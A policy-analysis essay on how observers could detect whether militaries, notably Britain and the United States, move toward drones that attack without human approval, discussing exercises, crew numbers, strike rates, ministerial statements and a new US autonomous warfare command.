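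Observers at an exercise could test whether an army's drones attack without human approval by asking the army to cut the radio links, then putting out a new target. If a drone attacks it, no operator can have approved that target. The target must be new because drones with last-mile autonomy go on attacking targets that pilots marked before the links went down. The army could still pass the test by leaving the drones' independent mode off for the day, or by loading different software before the observers arrive.

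An army may also skip the exercises. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, he said the Pentagon would test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He did not say that these tests would go without human approval. But if an army first tried an independent mode in combat, outsiders would have no earlier exercise to notice.

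Some exercises are also too ambiguous for outsiders to learn much from them. Breaking Defense described a Pentagon project called Swarm Forge, which will develop "novel ways of fighting with and against AI-enabled capabilities" by pairing elite units with technology companies. That probably means field experiments, which could involve drones that attack without approval, but could just as well involve defences against an enemy's drones.

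Buying drones is harder to hide than changing their software settings. An operator cannot approve a target during flight if the drone has no radio or cable link, so an order for thousands of such drones would show that an army expects to attack without that approval, unless it plans to send them all to fixed coordinates. Altmann also proposes that states exchange information about their remotely controlled weapons, including photographs and sizes. Photographs might reveal a new version of a known drone without its antennas, like the Molniya over Zaporizhzhia, but not a change of mode in a drone that keeps them.

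CNAS also mentions limiting only features that outsiders can easily see and owners cannot easily change, such as size, range and warhead. States worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones could ban all small armed drones, however intelligent. Finding one would then be strong evidence of a violation. But Ukraine and Russia rely on small armed drones every day, and other armies have been learning from them, so states seem unlikely to sign such a ban.

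Crew numbers might reveal a plan to use more drones than people can control. At three to six people per drone, the range CSIS gave for Ukraine, an army that wanted 1,000 drones in the air at once would need 3,000 to 6,000 people. If it trained only 500, outsiders could reasonably ask whether people would be choosing the targets. There might be an innocent explanation, since better navigation software can let one pilot oversee several drones and take control of each one only for the attack.

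A growing workforce is ambiguous too, because drones need mechanics, planners and people to prepare mission files whether or not somebody approves each target.

Once fighting starts, outsiders can compare the pace of attacks with how fast operators could approve them. If an army has 40 operators who each need 20 seconds to study a target, together they can approve 120 attacks a minute. If 300 drones then hit separate moving vehicles within one minute, at least 180 of those attacks must have gone ahead without an operator properly studying the target. Altmann's test for suspicious swarms uses the same reasoning.

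An army could avoid suspicion by staying below 120 attacks a minute, and this evidence appears only after the first use. It may still give warning of something worse. If an army starts with a few attacks and needs months to make its independent mode effective, an enemy that recognises those attacks has months to prepare. Japan had such an interval after December 1941 and wasted much of it.

Even a government that can examine the site of an attack may struggle to tell whether a person or software chose the target. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones aimed at a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*, the Latvian military discussed the possibility that the drones had locked on to the wrong facility by themselves after jamming disrupted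 them. Latvia is friendly with Ukraine and could ask it what had happened, but an enemy would have only the wreckage to examine.

### What the British debate gave away

Policy changes can reveal what governments are thinking before any weapon changes, and Britain's debate has been unusually open. On 23 April 2026 the defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that his department "explicitly rules out" autonomous capabilities without "context appropriate human involvement" (Parallel Parliament, *Armed Forces*, 2026). About five weeks later Al Carns, the armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required". He said enemies would not care about having a human in the loop.

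The newspaper reported that ministers were re-examining the rule that people must always choose targets, and that some officials wanted human involvement to be optional. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported on 1 June that other NATO countries were debating similar changes.

Carns insisted that his views fitted existing policy, and he may have been right, so this may be a less clear sign than it looks. The 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but it does not say that a person must approve each target. Carns pointed out that some British missiles already fly forward, identify targets and strike them, as Brimstone does in its self-guided mode. Jessica Dorsey, a specialist in international law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that no specific British commitment explicitly bans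 removing people from targeting decisions, though doing so could strain the law on responsibility and the protection of civilians.

Britain could therefore stop requiring approval of each target for some weapons without changing its written policy, so it might never announce the change.

Carns was also asking for an ability, not announcing a decision to use it. A weapon that normally keeps a human in the loop but can remove the human "when required" may well be a switchable weapon. It is unclear from his remarks when Britain would consider this required, and the government may not know until it is fighting a war under heavy jamming.

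Other evidence suggested the same thing, though not conclusively. In February the government had begun reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous military systems, which it said must be "updated to be fit for the current era of threat". David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission in 2014 that doubted whether autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from fighters. He has since changed his mind, according to Vesti.bg's *Роботи с морал?* (2026), which relays an interview with the Guardian. Omand now thinks software could apply moral limits set by people, and that people will inevitably end up on the loop rather than in it. Because he no longer runs an agency, his change of mind is better evidence of expert opinion than of government plans.

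Over the summer, Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and the post of defence secretary passed from John Healey to Dan Jarvis and then to Wes Streeting, according to Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026). In October, Cole and Wilkinson wrote in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) that the new government had committed itself further to its ambitions for AI. After Britain joined the UN consensus on preparing an instrument on autonomous weapons, Pollard still promised "context-appropriate human involvement", as UA.News reports in *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*. He had used almost the same phrase in April, so outsiders can learn little from it about whether policy is changing.

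British contracts are more informative about capability. In January the Ministry of Defence named 26 companies that would develop decision software for Asgard, a programme meant to help the army find and strike targets faster and at greater distances. Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems* reports that the work covers the "Decide" part of the cycle from sensing a target to striking it. The ministry says the software will support people's decisions and that it has no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon. Even if both statements are true, software that recommends targets to people could still become part of a weapon that strikes without a human decision.

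Records of the harm from attacks could show whether anything had changed in practice. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. If the ministry has no reliable count from the years when people approved the attacks, outsiders will find it hard to notice a rise after people stop approving them.

### What a new American command reveals

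American policy has become harder to follow in at least one respect. Outsiders learned of the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine about two months after it was approved. The document is not classified, according to *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Straits Times. The Pentagon had published earlier editions online, sometimes after freedom of information requests, but the public can now get only the outdated 2018 version. The revision of the directive on autonomous weapons is also overdue.

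The Autonomous Warfare Command has been much more visible. The Senate Armed Services Committee advanced a plan for a four-star command for robotic and autonomous systems in June 2026, about three weeks before Hegseth put nearly all of the Pentagon's drone programmes under a single office, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Pentagon’s New Drone Czar*. Hegseth's own version of the command followed at the end of September. The US military has 11 combatant commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026).

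A memo of 30 November then set the timetable. The team building the command was to discuss its legal powers with Congress by the end of December, and the Pentagon was to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. Operations are planned to start in October 2027, nearly 16 months after the Senate committee's proposal. Vincent notes that a new combatant command must be authorised by law. But according to the memo, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act, so the remaining steps could become less public.

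Sixteen months gives observers a long time to watch the reorganisation, but the command's creation does not show that the United States has decided to drop human approval. The command's approved mission is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by building cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement does not mention who or what chooses the targets. A government that wanted people to approve every attack might also create a command like this, because it would still need someone to buy the drones and train the crews.

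The budget is ambiguous in the same way. Vesti.bg reports that the American budget for 2027 sets aside $54 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems". That figure covers both drones that people fly and drones that might fly and attack by themselves, so a rise could mean more of either.

Once the command exists, it could shorten the lead time of a later decision, because its staff could write the doctrine, run the trials and train the crews in peacetime, much as Stark's planners did in 1941. David Petraeus, a former director of the CIA, argues that the United States still has no doctrine for autonomous formations. If the command publishes one, outsiders might learn more from the doctrine's rules on approval than from the number of drones the command buys.

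### Warning that comes too early

A German deserter reported the preparations for the gas attack at Ypres, but an army that has already tested its weapons without human control may have no comparable preparations to make just before using them that way. The signs appear earlier, in peacetime, when outsiders can see drones, exercises and new commands but not whether the army intends to attack without human approval. Better spying can't always reveal that intention, because it may not exist yet. A government might sincerely plan to keep human approval, then drop it after a week of heavy jamming.

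One objection is that this is hardly warning at all, because if every serious army owns weapons that could attack without approval, ownership does not help predict which armies will use them that way. The example of exercises without operator links shows how a sign can become less informative. At first, outsiders saw these exercises in 20 per cent of cases that did not lead to abandonment, and seeing them raised the probability of abandonment from 5 to 14 per cent. If that share grows to 40 per cent as more armies train for jamming, the same exercises raise the probability only to about 7 per cent. If it reaches 60 per cent, the probability stays at 5 per cent.

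Some of these capabilities may already be common. The Financial Times reports that Ukraine uses the Saker Scout, a drone that looks for 47 preset categories of military equipment as well as infantry. Russia is thought to use Lancet drones with advanced computer vision, though it is unclear how much people are involved in their attacks. The capability is publicly known in both armies, but outsiders still disagree about whether a person or the software picks the targets.

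The reply is correct about timing, since a capability that everybody has cannot show when a particular army will use it. But peacetime signs still help outsiders estimate how large a first attack could be, and an army can prepare for that without guessing its rival's intentions. It can spread out its launchers, buy decoys and train its crews to work under attack. These measures cost money even if the attack never comes, but they do not require anybody to recognise a decision within three days, and unlike dropping human approval, they need not frighten the rival.

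Outsiders can also compare an army with its own past. If a brigade has always brought one control station for every ten drones and then deploys with one for every hundred, they learn more from that change than from knowing it owns drones with an independent mode. But an army can avoid giving even this sign if it keeps its old habits and changes only the software setting.

To regain dependable warning just before use, states would have to lengthen the lead time again. CNAS mentions putting compliant code in read-only memory or custom chips, which the owner could not alter with an update. An army that wanted to drop human approval would then have to make new chips and fit them to its weapons one by one, and outsiders could again watch its factories and workshops for signs of this. But the army would have to agree to such hardware in peacetime, despite the danger of jamming.
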